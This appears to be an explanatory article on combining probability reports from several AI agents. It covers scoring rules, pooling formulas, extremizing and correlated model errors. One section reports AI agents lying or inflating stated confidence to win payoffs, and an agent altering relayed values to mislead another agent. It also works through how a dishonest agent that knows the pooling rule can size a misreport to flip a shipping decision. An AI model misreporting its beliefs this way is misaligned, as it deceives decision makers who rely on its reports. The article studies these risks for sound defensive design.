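# Pooling probabilistic opinions from several AI agents, some of which may be unreliable or dishonest

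## The setting: agents with evidence, reported probabilities and a decision maker

Opinion pooling means combining several probabilities for the same claim into one. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025), a survey of the philosophical work on the subject, begins with three epidemiologists who put the chance that polio will be gone by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. A policymaker who consults them may need a single figure. The same problem arises with several AI agents, typically large language models (programs trained to predict and produce text), that each hold some evidence on a question. The agents may share their evidence or opinions with one another. Each then reports a probability to a decision maker, a person or another program that has to act. Some agents may judge their evidence badly, and others may judge it well but report a different probability from the one they reached.

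Such systems already exist. In *Send Probabilities, Not Answers*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave each of 32 cameras in a simulated room its own vision agent, which reported the probability that an object was present. Combining these probabilities gave 96.6% accuracy (averaged over present and absent objects), compared with 73.3% for a team that reported an object present whenever any agent said "yes". The forecasting system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) runs several agents independently on one question, has a supervisor agent look into their disagreements, and then applies a statistical correction. The camera experiment also shows why a probability is more useful than a yes or no, which only indicates whether the agent's probability is above one half and so loses the difference between a confident yes and a marginal one.

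### A batch of medicine

A manufacturer has a batch of medicine that may be contaminated. The prior, which is the probability of contamination before anyone examines the batch, is 0.2, based on experience with similar batches. Discarding the batch costs 1 whether or not it is contaminated. Shipping it costs 2 if it is contaminated and nothing if it is clean. If the probability of contamination is p, shipping costs 2p on average, so the manufacturer should discard the batch whenever p is above one half.

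Agent A holds a positive lab test. Suppose the test comes back positive for 90% of contaminated batches and 15% of clean ones. Of 1,000 batches, 200 are contaminated and 180 of those test positive, while 120 of the 800 clean ones do too. A positive test therefore leaves 180 contaminated batches out of 300, and A's posterior, its probability after taking the evidence into account, is 0.60. Bayes' rule gets there faster in odds, p/(1 − p):

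posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the batch is contaminated than if it is clean, here 90/15 = 6. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 by 6 gives posterior odds of 1.5, which correspond to a probability of 1.5/2.5 = 0.60, as before. Agent B has a temperature log showing a warm spell, which is three times as common with contaminated batches as with clean ones. Agent C has the supplier's record, which is good, and such a record is half as common with contaminated batches as with clean ones.

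| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Its natural logarithm | Posterior odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lab test | 6 | +1.79 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| B: temperature log | 3 | +1.10 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| C: supplier record | 1/2 | −0.69 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| All three items | 9 | +2.20 | 2.25 | 0.69 |

Someone who saw all three items would report a probability of 0.69 and discard the batch. Evidence that multiplies the odds adds to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Here the prior is −1.39, the three items together add 2.20, and the total of 0.81 is the logarithm of 2.25. Log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of one half, and the sign of a contribution shows whether the evidence raises or lowers the probability.

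Multiplying the three ratios assumes that the agents' evidence is conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the batch is contaminated, one agent's evidence gives no further information about another's. Under this assumption, a positive test is as common among contaminated batches that had a warm spell as among those that did not, and the same holds for clean batches. Across all batches, positive tests and warm spells are still correlated, because both are more common when there is contamination.

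Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested this situation experimentally. Each of three language-model agents saw a private instrument that read a machine's state correctly 70% of the time (a likelihood ratio of 7/3 for a "faulty" reading), and all three saw a shared inspection. Chu and Shen combined the agents' stated probabilities with a formula that counts the shared information only once. For both of the main models they tested, the result matched the exact Bayesian answer in all 32 possible patterns of readings.

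The same work has an example in which conditional independence fails. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, the other knows which one the warehouse delivered, and both types are equally likely. Whatever it has seen, each agent correctly reports a 50% probability that the customer got the right connector. The two facts together settle the question, but no formula can recover the answer from two reports of 50%.

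In the medicine example, the reports preserve all the relevant information, because anyone who knows the prior can divide A's odds of 1.5 by the prior odds of 0.25 to recover the likelihood ratio of 6. The pooled probability of 0.69 is also the best estimate this evidence allows. David Blackwell's theory of how to compare sources of information, which *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) applies to groups of language-model agents, implies that no way of combining what the agents know can support better decisions than having all their private evidence.

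### Calibration and scores

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 60% of the batches to which it gives 0.60 turn out to be contaminated. A calibrated agent can still be useless. If 20% of all batches are contaminated, an agent that ignored every test and always reported 0.20 would be perfectly calibrated, but its reports wouldn't help distinguish contaminated batches from clean ones.

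Scoring each report against its outcome distinguishes agent A from the agent that always says 0.20, even though the two are equally well calibrated. The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a contaminated batch and 0 for a clean one. Lower scores are better. The agent that always says 0.20 averages 0.16, while agent A, which reports 0.60 after a positive test and about 0.03 after a negative one, averages 0.09.

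The Brier score also favors candor. If A believes 0.60 and reports it, the score will be 0.16 with probability 0.6 and 0.36 with probability 0.4, or 0.24 on average. Exaggerating to 0.90 would raise that to 0.33. In general an agent that believes q and reports r expects a score of

q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

and since only the second term depends on the report, the best report is r = q. Statisticians call a score proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected result, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

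The logarithmic score is strictly proper too. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what happened, so A's 0.60 scores 0.51 if the batch is contaminated and 0.92 if it is clean. The two scores differ on confident mistakes. A report of 0.01 on a contaminated batch gets a Brier score of 0.98, where the worst possible is 1. Its logarithmic score is 4.6, and that penalty grows without limit as the report approaches zero. Chu and Shen, who use the logarithmic score, keep every report at least a millionth away from 0 and 1 to cap the penalty for any single answer at about 13.8.

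### Unreliable agents and dishonest agents

A proper score gives an agent a reason to report its true belief only if the agent is trying to score well, and it cannot make the agent better at judging evidence. An unreliable agent reports what it believes but is often wrong or badly calibrated, while a dishonest agent misreports its belief to move the result. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates honest error with a football linesman who tries hard to call offside correctly but sometimes gets it wrong, misleading even a capable referee.

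*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. It then puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement and checks whether the model contradicts that answer. This separates lying, which is contradicting one's own belief with intent to mislead, from merely having a false belief. Across 27 models, the ones trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the correlations can't be assumed to hold for current ones, but they do show that accuracy is not evidence of honesty.

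An agent can misreport without any instruction to deceive. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, asked agents how confident they were in their own contributions, then asked again under a payoff that rewarded having their contributions selected. The contributions and evidence stayed the same, but stated confidence rose by an average of 0.218 relative to a neutral second request. In the experiments in *The Confidence Game* (2026), an agent was told its true chance of being right and chose what confidence to show a user who would decide whether to delegate the task. The agent still departed from honest reporting, though less than game theory predicted. Because it had been told the true probability, its misreporting is harder to explain as a reconsidered estimate.

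The process has five stages: evidence, exchange, report, pooling and action. Unreliable and dishonest agents do harm at different stages. An unreliable agent makes its mistake at the evidence stage. For example, if A treats its test as having a likelihood ratio of 30 instead of 6, it arrives in good faith at a probability of 0.88.

If the agents talk before they report, B and C incorporate A's misreading into their own posteriors, and the decision maker receives three reports that share the same error. A dishonest agent can also use these conversations to mislead the others deliberately. In an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent relayed the values of several targets to a second agent, which had to choose using only that information. The first agent changed the values slightly, most often turning a 2 into a 1 or a 1 into a 2, which kept its messages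 believable. The second agent picked the inflated targets, and the first collected the good ones.

Sharing evidence between agents can make the pooled probability less accurate even when every agent is honest and competent. If A shows B the lab test, B's correct posterior becomes 0.82. Suppose the decision maker does not know about this conversation and multiplies the evidence behind the three reports as if it were independent. She then counts the test twice and gets 0.93 instead of 0.69.

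A single dishonest agent can change the decision by misreporting its probability. Suppose C wants the batch shipped and reports 0.05 instead of its honest 0.11. If the decision maker combines the reports correctly on the assumption that all are honest, the result drops from 0.69 to 0.49, just under the threshold, so the decision maker ships the batch. At the honest result of 0.69, shipping has an expected cost of 1.38, compared with 1 for discarding. A misreport of six percentage points was enough because the honest result was not far from the threshold. Had B's evidence been much stronger, the same misreport would have lowered the result without changing the decision.

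The decision maker pools the reports and chooses the action, so the agents affect these steps only through what they send. An unreliable C might send the same 0.05 as a dishonest C because it trusts supplier records too much, and the decision maker cannot tell the two apart from a single batch. Over many batches, the decision maker can use past results to detect a steady tendency to overrate supplier records and correct for it. But a dishonest agent can report accurately for as long as that serves its aims and lie only about the batch it cares about. If it knows the pooling rule, it can work out how large the lie has to be.

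### One decision maker, many experts

The problem of pooling opinions from human experts is much older than AI agents. French, Hanea and colleagues (2021), in *Introduction and Overview of Structured Expert Judgement*, date theoretical work on it to at least the 1960s, and arguably a century or two earlier. They call it the expert problem, in which someone outside a group of experts asks them for advice and is responsible for what follows. They distinguish it from the case where the group itself must decide. Members of such a group can claim an equal say on grounds of fairness, even if the others think them poorly calibrated, but an outside decision maker doesn't owe the experts an equal say and may discount or correct any of them. French and colleagues also limit the experts to questions of fact and leave values to the decision maker. In the medicine example, the agents therefore report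 the chance of contamination and don't need to know the consequences of a bad shipment.

In *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968), Robert Winkler considered a decision maker who knows little about some quantity, consults several experts and has to merge their probability distributions. He compared mathematical formulas with feedback and group discussion. Two mathematical approaches developed, and by 1986 the literature was large enough for Genest and Zidek to publish a critique with an annotated bibliography, *Combining Probability Distributions*.

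The first approach applies a fixed formula, an opinion pool, to the reports. The simplest is an average, which may give some experts more weight than others. The second approach treats the reports as data. *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974) presented this as the first theory of the use of experts wholly consistent with the Bayesian view of probability, and *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) reviews it under the name "supra Bayesian". The decision maker starts from a prior and considers how likely the expert would be to make this report if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose A has reported 0.60 for 40% of contaminated batches and 20% of clean ones over its whole record. Then a report of 0.60 from A has a likelihood ratio of only 2, and the decision maker should move from 0.20 to 0.33. A calibrated expert's report needs no such discount.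 Morris's later *Combining Expert Judgments* proves that, for a single calibrated expert and a continuous quantity, the decision maker should multiply the expert's probabilities by the decision maker's own prior.

In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) propose using the second approach to run teams of AI agents. Their untested example is a software outage with three candidate causes. Agents inspect logs and recent code changes, then send messages to a controlling program. The program treats each message as a noisy observation and uses Bayes' rule to update its probability for each cause. The agents don't need to reason in a Bayesian way.

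In principle, the second approach covers everything that can go wrong with a report, because unreliability and dishonesty both change how likely an agent is to say what it says. But those likelihoods are hard to specify. According to French and colleagues, they have to reflect how well each expert expresses uncertainty in numbers, how the experts' shared knowledge and training affect their answers, how far their views overlap with the decision maker's, and any conflicts of interest. For many years this proved too hard, and workable methods are recent. The decision maker has far less to specify when using a fixed formula, which helps explain why the equally weighted average is still so widely used.

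## Rules for combining several probabilities into one

In the medicine example, the manufacturer has to combine reports of 0.60, 0.43 and 0.11, starting from a prior of 0.2. The linear pool takes a weighted average:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ to pₙ are the reports, and the weights w₁ to wₙ are fixed numbers, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The other common rules work on the odds, written o. The geometric pool is

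pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

which amounts to a weighted average of the log-odds. The multiplicative pool drops the weights:

pooled odds = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ

Its prior-corrected version also divides by the prior odds, o₀, once for every agent after the first:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ) / o₀^(n−1)

With equal weights where a rule has them, the medicine reports give four different answers.

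| Rule | Calculation | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | (0.60 + 0.43 + 0.11)/3 | 0.38 |
| Geometric pool | odds: cube root of 1.5 × 0.75 × 0.125 = 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Multiplicative pool | odds: 1.5 × 0.75 × 0.125 = 0.141 | 0.12 |
| Prior-corrected multiplicative pool | odds: 0.141/0.25² = 2.25 | 0.69 |

Only the last rule gives 0.69, the probability that someone with all three items of evidence would reach. The other three rules give results below one half, so the manufacturer would wrongly ship the batch if it used any of them.

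The log-odds show where the other rules go wrong. Each agent's log-odds are the sum of the prior, −1.39, and that agent's own evidence. The multiplicative pool adds the three reports, so it includes all the evidence (+2.20) but counts the prior three times (−4.16). The total is −1.96, or a probability of 0.12. The correction removes the two extra copies of the prior, which gives the right log-odds, 0.81. The geometric pool divides the −1.96 by three, which leaves one copy of the prior but only a third of the evidence. The average doesn't separate as simply into prior and evidence, but it can never exceed the highest reported probability, 0.60, although A's and B's evidence together would justify a probability of 0.82.

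Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, derives the correction from Bayes' rule. For each hypothesis H (here, contaminated or clean), the probability given everyone's evidence is proportional to

P(H) × P(E₁|H) × … × P(Eₙ|H)

where Eᵢ is agent i's evidence and P(Eᵢ|H) is its probability if H is true. Multiplying these terms requires conditional independence. By Bayes' rule, agent i's report pᵢ(H) satisfies P(Eᵢ|H) = pᵢ(H) × P(Eᵢ)/P(H). Putting this into the product gives

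p₁(H) × … × pₙ(H) / P(H)^(n−1)

because P(Eᵢ) is the same for every hypothesis and cancels. The agents never have to describe their evidence, which may be too complicated to pass on.

The decision maker needs to know the prior, though. Dietrich shows that when every member of a group reports 0.7, what the group should believe depends on their prior. Suppose three agents have independent evidence. If the prior was 0.5, each agent has found evidence for the claim, and the pooled probability is 0.93. If it was 0.7, the evidence has not changed any agent's probability, and the pooled probability stays at 0.7. If it was 0.9, each agent has found evidence against the claim, and the pooled probability falls to 0.14.

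Agents may also start from different priors. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, extend the correction to this case by dividing each agent's odds by that agent's own prior odds, then multiplying the group's prior odds by all the results. They suggest that a group without a prior of its own could form one by geometrically pooling its members' priors. Mistakes about priors can greatly distort the result. Suppose C had started from 0.1 and honestly reported 0.05. If the manufacturer thinks C started from 0.2 like the others, she overestimates how strongly the supplier record counts against contamination, and her result drops from 0.69 to exactly 0.50.

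### Averaging event by event

One reason to use the average, despite its poor performance here, is that it lets a decision maker treat a large question piece by piece. Dietrich and List call a pool eventwise independent if the pooled probability of each event depends only on the agents' probabilities for that event. They also consider unanimity preservation, which means that if all agents hold the same opinions, the pool returns those opinions. Around 1980, Aczél and Wagner, and also McConway, proved that the linear pools are the only ones with both properties when there are at least three possibilities.

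To see why, suppose a batch may be clean, lightly contaminated or heavily contaminated. The pooled probability of "contaminated" must equal the pooled probability of "lightly" plus that of "heavily". A formula that works event by event must therefore give the same result whether one adds the probabilities before or after pooling them. Only weighted sums do that, and unanimity requires the weights to add up to 1. If the only possibilities are clean and contaminated, neither divides further, and the geometric pool also passes both tests. The theorem is therefore no reason for the manufacturer to average on her yes-or-no question.

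The geometric pool loses the property when there are three or more possibilities. It then takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each possibility and rescales the results to add up to 1. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, one person gives heavy rain 1/6, light rain 1/3 and no rain 1/2. Another swaps the first two figures. Both give no rain a probability of 1/2, and pooling "rain" against "no rain" keeps it at 1/2, but pooling over all three possibilities raises it to about 0.51. The result depends on how finely the question is divided, even though the extra detail is irrelevant to whether it will rain.

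Working event by event also protects against manipulation of the agenda, because nobody can change the pooled probability of snow by adding hail to the list of questions. But Dietrich and List point out that each agent's weight must then be the same for every event, since otherwise the pooled probabilities may not sum to 1. This is a drawback when agents specialize, because an agent that is good at detecting contamination but poor at judging its severity can't have a high weight on the first question and a low weight on the second. Working event by event is also odd for composite events, since there is no obvious reason why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should ignore what the agents think about snow and wind separately.

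### Shared and private information

The main argument for the geometric pool is that it is externally Bayesian, meaning that the result is the same whether the agents update on shared news before pooling or the decision maker pools first and then updates. Suppose all three agents learn that the batch has a broken seal. Broken seals are four times as common with contaminated batches as with clean ones, and are conditionally independent of the other evidence. The geometric pool gives 0.68 either way. The average gives 0.65 if the agents update first and 0.71 if the manufacturer averages first. Dietrich and List want a pool to be externally Bayesian because otherwise someone who controlled when the news came out could influence the result.

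The proof is one line of algebra. Updating multiplies each agent's odds by the likelihood ratio L of the news. The geometric pool raises these factors to powers that add up to 1, so the pooled odds are also multiplied by L. The plain multiplicative pool fails because it counts L once per agent, which gives L³ for three agents. Elkin and Pettigrew use a narrower version of the condition, in which the news always establishes that some proposition is true. Such news gives each possibility a likelihood of 1 or 0, and cubing leaves both numbers unchanged, so multiplicative pools satisfy their version. External Bayesianity and unanimity don't quite single out the geometric pool, because they also allow weights that vary in certain ways with the reports. Dietrich and List say that ruling those out takes further technical conditions with little independent appeal.

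Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that fixed weights are desirable. In their example, two equally expert racegoers disagree about whether a horse won yesterday, and then both read that it did. The one who had thought so now has the better record and arguably deserves more weight in the forecast for today's race. A theorem of Howard Raiffa's gives the exact adjustment. Each agent's weight is multiplied by the probability that agent gave to the news, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. With these new weights, pooling the updated probabilities linearly gives the same result as updating the original linear pool. If the racegoers had equal weights and gave the win probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their new weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

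Dietrich and List's reservation about external Bayesianity leads to their main conclusion. The condition makes sense when the agents all have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. In that case, the group should count a new piece of evidence once, and if the agents all report the same probability, the group should adopt it. If three agents instead have separate pieces of private evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, the group should multiply its odds by 4³. Preserving unanimity also becomes less appealing, because three experts who each reached 0.9 from a much lower prior, on independent evidence, should together be more confident than 0.9.

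For private information, Dietrich and List propose a different condition, that the result should be the same whether one agent learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. They prove that only multiplicative pools satisfy this condition, though the product may include any fixed extra factor. The prior correction follows from a further requirement that when agents have learned nothing and all report the shared prior, the pooled result should equal that prior.

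The geometric pool is right for agents that have exchanged all their evidence, and the prior-corrected product is right for agents that have worked separately. The broken seal example shows how to combine shared and private information. If the manufacturer keeps using the old prior after everyone has learned of the seal, she counts the seal three times and gets 0.99. If she includes it in the shared prior instead, raising the prior odds from 0.25 to 1, the formula gives the correct answer of 0.90. This works because everyone knows about the seal. When only some of the agents share a piece of information, Dietrich and List say that neither pool is right and the correct formula is more complicated. Multiplying is also wrong when the agents' private information is correlated.

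On this account the linear pool's only justification is fairness, which an outside decision maker can disregard. Elkin and Pettigrew are more favorable to it, and their arguments are about accuracy and action. With squared error, the average always beats the typical agent:

error of the average = average error of the agents − average squared distance of the reports from their average

In the medicine example, the average's Brier score is 0.041 lower than the mean score of the three agents, whether or not the batch is contaminated. This result has the advantage of requiring no assumption about the evidence, but it only compares the average with an agent picked at random. Given all the evidence, the expected Brier score is 0.31 for the average and 0.21 for the prior-corrected product.

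A second result is that for any pooled opinion that is not a weighted average of the agents' opinions, there is an alternative that every agent expects to be more accurate. The linear pool is also the only one that never reverses a unanimous preference between two actions, as long as the agents value the outcomes in the same way. These properties are valuable to a committee whose members have to stand behind the joint opinion, but less so to the manufacturer. Suppose two agents with independent evidence each report 0.40, and each would therefore ship the batch. Given their combined evidence, the probability is 0.64, so she should discard the batch even though both agents advise shipping it.

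Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no pooling rule does everything, and that it is often better to start from the purpose of pooling than from a list of attractive properties. Someone summarizing the views of Shakespeare scholars has different needs from someone deciding whether a company's board is to blame for an accident. They also discuss pooling into a range of probabilities, which avoids some of the conflicts between properties. They judge multiplicative pooling the best of the rules they cover for carrying over the evidence behind the individual opinions. They add that asking for the evidence itself may be easier if the rule requires the agents to state very detailed opinions. This objection is weak when the question is yes-or-no.

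### Treating the reports as evidence

All these formulas rely on the agents being calibrated, or at least on their mistakes following a simple pattern. The fully Bayesian approach that began with Morris does without this. With several agents, the decision maker updates on all the reports, r₁ to rₙ, at once:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(r₁, …, rₙ | contaminated) / P(r₁, …, rₙ | clean)

Each of the two probabilities covers all the reports jointly, so they can also account for agents that copy each other or share evidence. If the agents are calibrated and their reports are conditionally independent, the fraction becomes the product of each agent's odds divided by the prior odds, and the formula becomes the prior-corrected product.

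This approach is difficult because it requires so many probabilities. If every agent rounds its report to the nearest tenth, each has 11 possible reports. Three agents can then produce 1,331 combinations, and the manufacturer needs the probability of each one for contaminated batches and again for clean ones, or 2,660 free numbers. With ten agents there are about 26 billion combinations. Assuming conditional independence reduces the three-agent case to 60 numbers, but it also rules out copying and shared evidence, which were among the reasons for using the full approach.

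Dietrich objects that it is unclear where the prior and all these likelihoods would come from, and that a group trying to agree on them might face a harder pooling problem than the original one. The second objection doesn't apply to a single decision maker, who doesn't have to agree with anyone, but the first does, especially with new agents that have no track record. Dietrich and List nonetheless grant that, from a strictly Bayesian point of view, the approach is very natural and may even be what rationality requires. A decision maker can treat it as the standard and the simpler pools as approximations, each good under particular conditions.

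### Averages that are too cautious

Averaging can produce miscalibrated probabilities even when every agent is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the prior is one half and two agents each receive an independent private signal that is right 80% of the time, so each reports 0.8 or 0.2. Of 1,000 questions, both agents report 0.8 on about 340. The average for those questions is 0.8, but the claim is true in about 320 of them, or 94%.

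*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) cites a general theorem by Ranjan and Gneiting (2010). Under its conditions, a weighted average of calibrated forecasts that differ from one another is not itself calibrated, and the event frequencies are more extreme than the average. A calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome equals its own variance. Averaging two such forecasts, with weights w and 1 − w, also averages their covariances with the outcome, but the variance of the result is smaller than the average of the two variances by w(1 − w) times the mean squared difference between the forecasts. The average therefore varies too little. In the example, its covariance with the outcome is 0.09 and its variance only 0.061, a ratio of about 1.5, so an average forecast of 0.80 should have been 0.94.

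Elkin and Pettigrew describe a closely related problem. If a decision maker would adopt either agent's probability after hearing from that agent alone, she can't consistently adopt a weighted average after hearing from both, unless she is certain in advance that they will agree.

Extremizing corrects the excess caution. The usual formula multiplies the average log-odds by a factor γ greater than 1:

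pooled log-odds = γ × (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ)/n

where ℓᵢ is the log-odds of agent i's report. Setting γ = 1 gives the geometric pool, and γ = n gives the multiplicative pool. With two agents and γ = 2, two reports of 0.8 become 0.94, as they should. According to Tammet and colleagues, studies by Baron and colleagues and by Satopää and colleagues, both from 2014, found that extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, summarize the two reasons that Baron's group gave. One is that forecasters hold partly independent information. The other is that the probability scale ends at 0 and 1, so that random errors in a report near either end tend to push it toward the middle, and averaging keeps that distortion.

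The formula pushes the result away from one half, which is right only if one half was the prior. In the medicine example the average log-odds are −0.65. Multiplying by three gives −1.96, or 0.12, which is further from the truth than before. The manufacturer should extremize away from her prior, ℓ₀:

pooled log-odds = ℓ₀ + γ × (average log-odds − ℓ₀)

With γ = 3, the log-odds are −1.39 + 3 × 0.73 = 0.81, which corresponds to a probability of 0.69. The geometric pool of 0.34 was above the prior of 0.2, so the evidence on balance pointed toward contamination, and the correction has to strengthen it in that direction.

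Tammet and colleagues worked out the right extremizing factor γ for two agents and a prior of one half. If the agents are calibrated and their evidence is independent, γ should be 2. If both saw the same thing, γ should be 1, because any extremizing would count one observation as more than one. Overconfidence also lowers the right γ. If the evidence is independent and each agent reports log-odds k times as large as its evidence justifies, γ should be 2/k. This gives γ = 1, or no extremizing, when both agents double their log-odds, and γ = 4 when both halve them. When one agent doubles its log-odds and the other halves them, no single γ works well, and the two reports need different weights.

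Partly shared evidence is even harder to handle. Tammet and colleagues simulated agents that each had one shared and one private observation, and the best extremizing factor was only 1.2, which still left a sizable error. In an extreme case, suppose the agents start from even odds, the shared observation multiplies the odds by 4, and each private one divides them by 3. Both agents correctly report 0.57. The full evidence gives odds of 4/9, or a probability of 0.31, but extremizing two reports of 0.57 away from one half can only move the result upward. One factor can't fix this, because the shared observation should be counted once instead of twice, while both private observations should still be counted in full.

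### What the wrong rule costs

In the rest of their study, Tammet and colleagues examine when each rule is exact, meaning that it returns the true probability given the reports, and how much a decision maker loses by using it in other situations. Most of the formulas they cover combine reports of 0.3 and 0.8 into a value between 0.55 and 0.86. The average gives 0.55, the geometric pool 0.57 and the multiplicative pool 0.63. The probabilistic sum, p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, gives 0.86, but this is the chance that at least one of two independent events happens, not a pooled estimate for a single event. For example, if two programs pass a test independently with probabilities 0.3 and 0.8, the chance that at least one passes is 0.86. If the stronger program passes every test that the weaker one does, the chance is only 0.8.

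The average is exact when the reports describe alternative cases and only one of the cases applies. Suppose a question about "Cambridge" is equally likely to mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts, and the answer is yes with probability 0.3 under one reading and 0.8 under the other. The overall probability is the average, 0.55. If one reading were more likely than the other, its probability would get more weight. The medicine example is different because the agents there have two pieces of evidence about one case.

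For independent evidence, the multiplicative pool is exact when the prior is one half, and the prior-corrected version is exact for any prior. The geometric pool is exact when both agents repeat the same evidence or double their log-odds. It also exactly averages the counts from two equal-sized test runs of a model. If the runs find 12 and 18 failures in 20 tasks each, and both analysts start from the same flat prior over the failure rate, pooling their conclusions geometrically gives the same result as a single run with 15 failures in 20. Multiplying the conclusions gives the result of 30 failures in 40, which is right only if the two runs used different tasks.

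Tammet and colleagues measured the loss from a mismatch by simulating 100,000 rounds of each situation and scoring the rules with the logarithmic score, in bits (base-2 logarithms). The figures below are the extra loss per question compared with the exact rule.

| How the two reports arise | Average | Geometric pool | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report for each reading of an ambiguous question | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
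| Independent evidence, prior of one half | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, both agents double their log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

Bits per question can be converted into money by imagining a gambler who bets at even odds, putting a share q of her wealth on the event and the rest against it, where q is the pooled probability. If she averages independent evidence, she gains 0.089 fewer bits per question than she would with the exact rule, a loss of about a fifth. After 100 questions she has around 1/478 as much money as a gambler who used the exact rule. In a simulation with a prior of 0.3, leaving out the prior correction lost 0.056 bits per question.

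In the table, the geometric pool has the smallest worst-case loss, at 0.070 bits, compared with 0.089 for the average and 0.118 for the multiplicative pool. It may therefore be the cautious choice for someone who can't tell which situation she is in. But three constructed situations are weak evidence for a general policy, and none of them has a prior as far from one half as the manufacturer's.

Accuracy tests can hide these differences. For two reports, the average, the geometric pool and the uncorrected multiplicative pool all exceed one half when the reports add up to more than 1, and only then. A benchmark that only counts correct yes-or-no answers at that threshold would therefore rate the three rules equally. The rules can lead to different decisions when the possible errors carry unequal losses. In one test, releasing a faulty answer caused a loss of 1 and a human review caused a loss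 of 0.2, so review was worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeded 0.2. Using the wrong rule raised the avoidable loss from 0.165 to 0.182 per answer. The equivalence also fails with three or more reports, or when the prior correction is applied. In the medicine example, the correction alone reverses the decision.

Tammet and colleagues gave their simulations the right conditions and did not study how to infer them from data. Peng and colleagues tested pools on real forecasts about world events from 70 language-model forecasters. Across 1,121 pairs of forecasters, the plain average was at least as accurate as both members in 66% of pairs, and the equally weighted geometric pool in 61%. The geometric pool came within 5% of the Brier score of a stronger model outside the pair slightly more often (33% against 31%). With equal weights, the choice between these two rules mattered little,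 and weights learned from earlier forecasts mattered more. The fixed rules did not include the prior-corrected product, so the experiment does not show how much independent evidence was lost by averaging.

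## When agents make the same mistakes

The prior-corrected product gives the manufacturer the right answer only because her three agents' evidence is conditionally independent. Language models can break this assumption without communicating, because they learned from much of the same text and tend to make mistakes on the same questions.

### The effective number of agents

Suppose a decision maker averages the estimates of n agents. Each agent's error has mean zero and variance σ², and any two agents' errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Averaging divides the sum by n, which divides its variance by n²:

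variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

With m independent agents of the same quality, the variance would be σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

This m is the effective number of agents, and the formula goes back to Leslie Kish's *Survey Sampling* (1965). Nine agents count as nine if r is 0 and as one if r is 1. The formula can also be written as

1/m = r + (1 − r)/n

As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the first stays the same, so the effective number of agents cannot exceed 1/r when r is positive. If r is 0.4, five agents are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, twenty are equivalent to about 2.3, and the limit is 2.5.

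The formula gives the squared error of an average, and averaging is not always the best way to pool probabilities. In the earlier example, the agents' independent signals are each right 80% of the time and the prior is one half. If an agent's error is its report minus the outcome, any two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.64, because both reports are too low when the claim is true and too high when it is false. Averaging a thousand of these reports therefore reduces squared error only as much as averaging about 1.6 reports with uncorrelated errors would. But pooling the same thousand reports multiplicatively would almost certainly identify the truth. A high correlation between forecast errors limits what averaging can achieve, but it doesn't prove that the agents hold the same information. Scoring each agent's yes-or-no answer as right or wrong avoids this problem, and the agents' mistakes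 in this example are then uncorrelated.

### Measured correlations

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 language questions. In the main set, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' mistakes had a mean correlation of 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. With that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes.

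The majority vote was correct on 72.0% of the questions. To estimate what independent judges would have achieved, Kohli measured how often each model mistook one label for another at three levels of difficulty, then simulated votes with these error rates that were otherwise independent. The simulated panel was correct about 94% of the time. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the two figures.

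All nine models agreed on 319 questions and were right on 290 of them (90.9%), so the odds that a unanimous verdict was right were about 10 to 1. If the models had made their errors independently, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, and the odds would have been about 5,000 to 1. A decision maker who assumed independence would therefore wrongly act on a unanimous verdict when an action is worthwhile only with at least 99% certainty.

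The effective number stayed between about 1.9 and 2.5 on the other datasets and when Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels or made the models' answers more random. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Ambiguity in the questions can't be the main explanation for the shared mistakes, because the effective number was only 2.67 on the 179 questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. But many of the questions were ambiguous, so some of the shared mistakes may be defensible readings that most annotators rejected.

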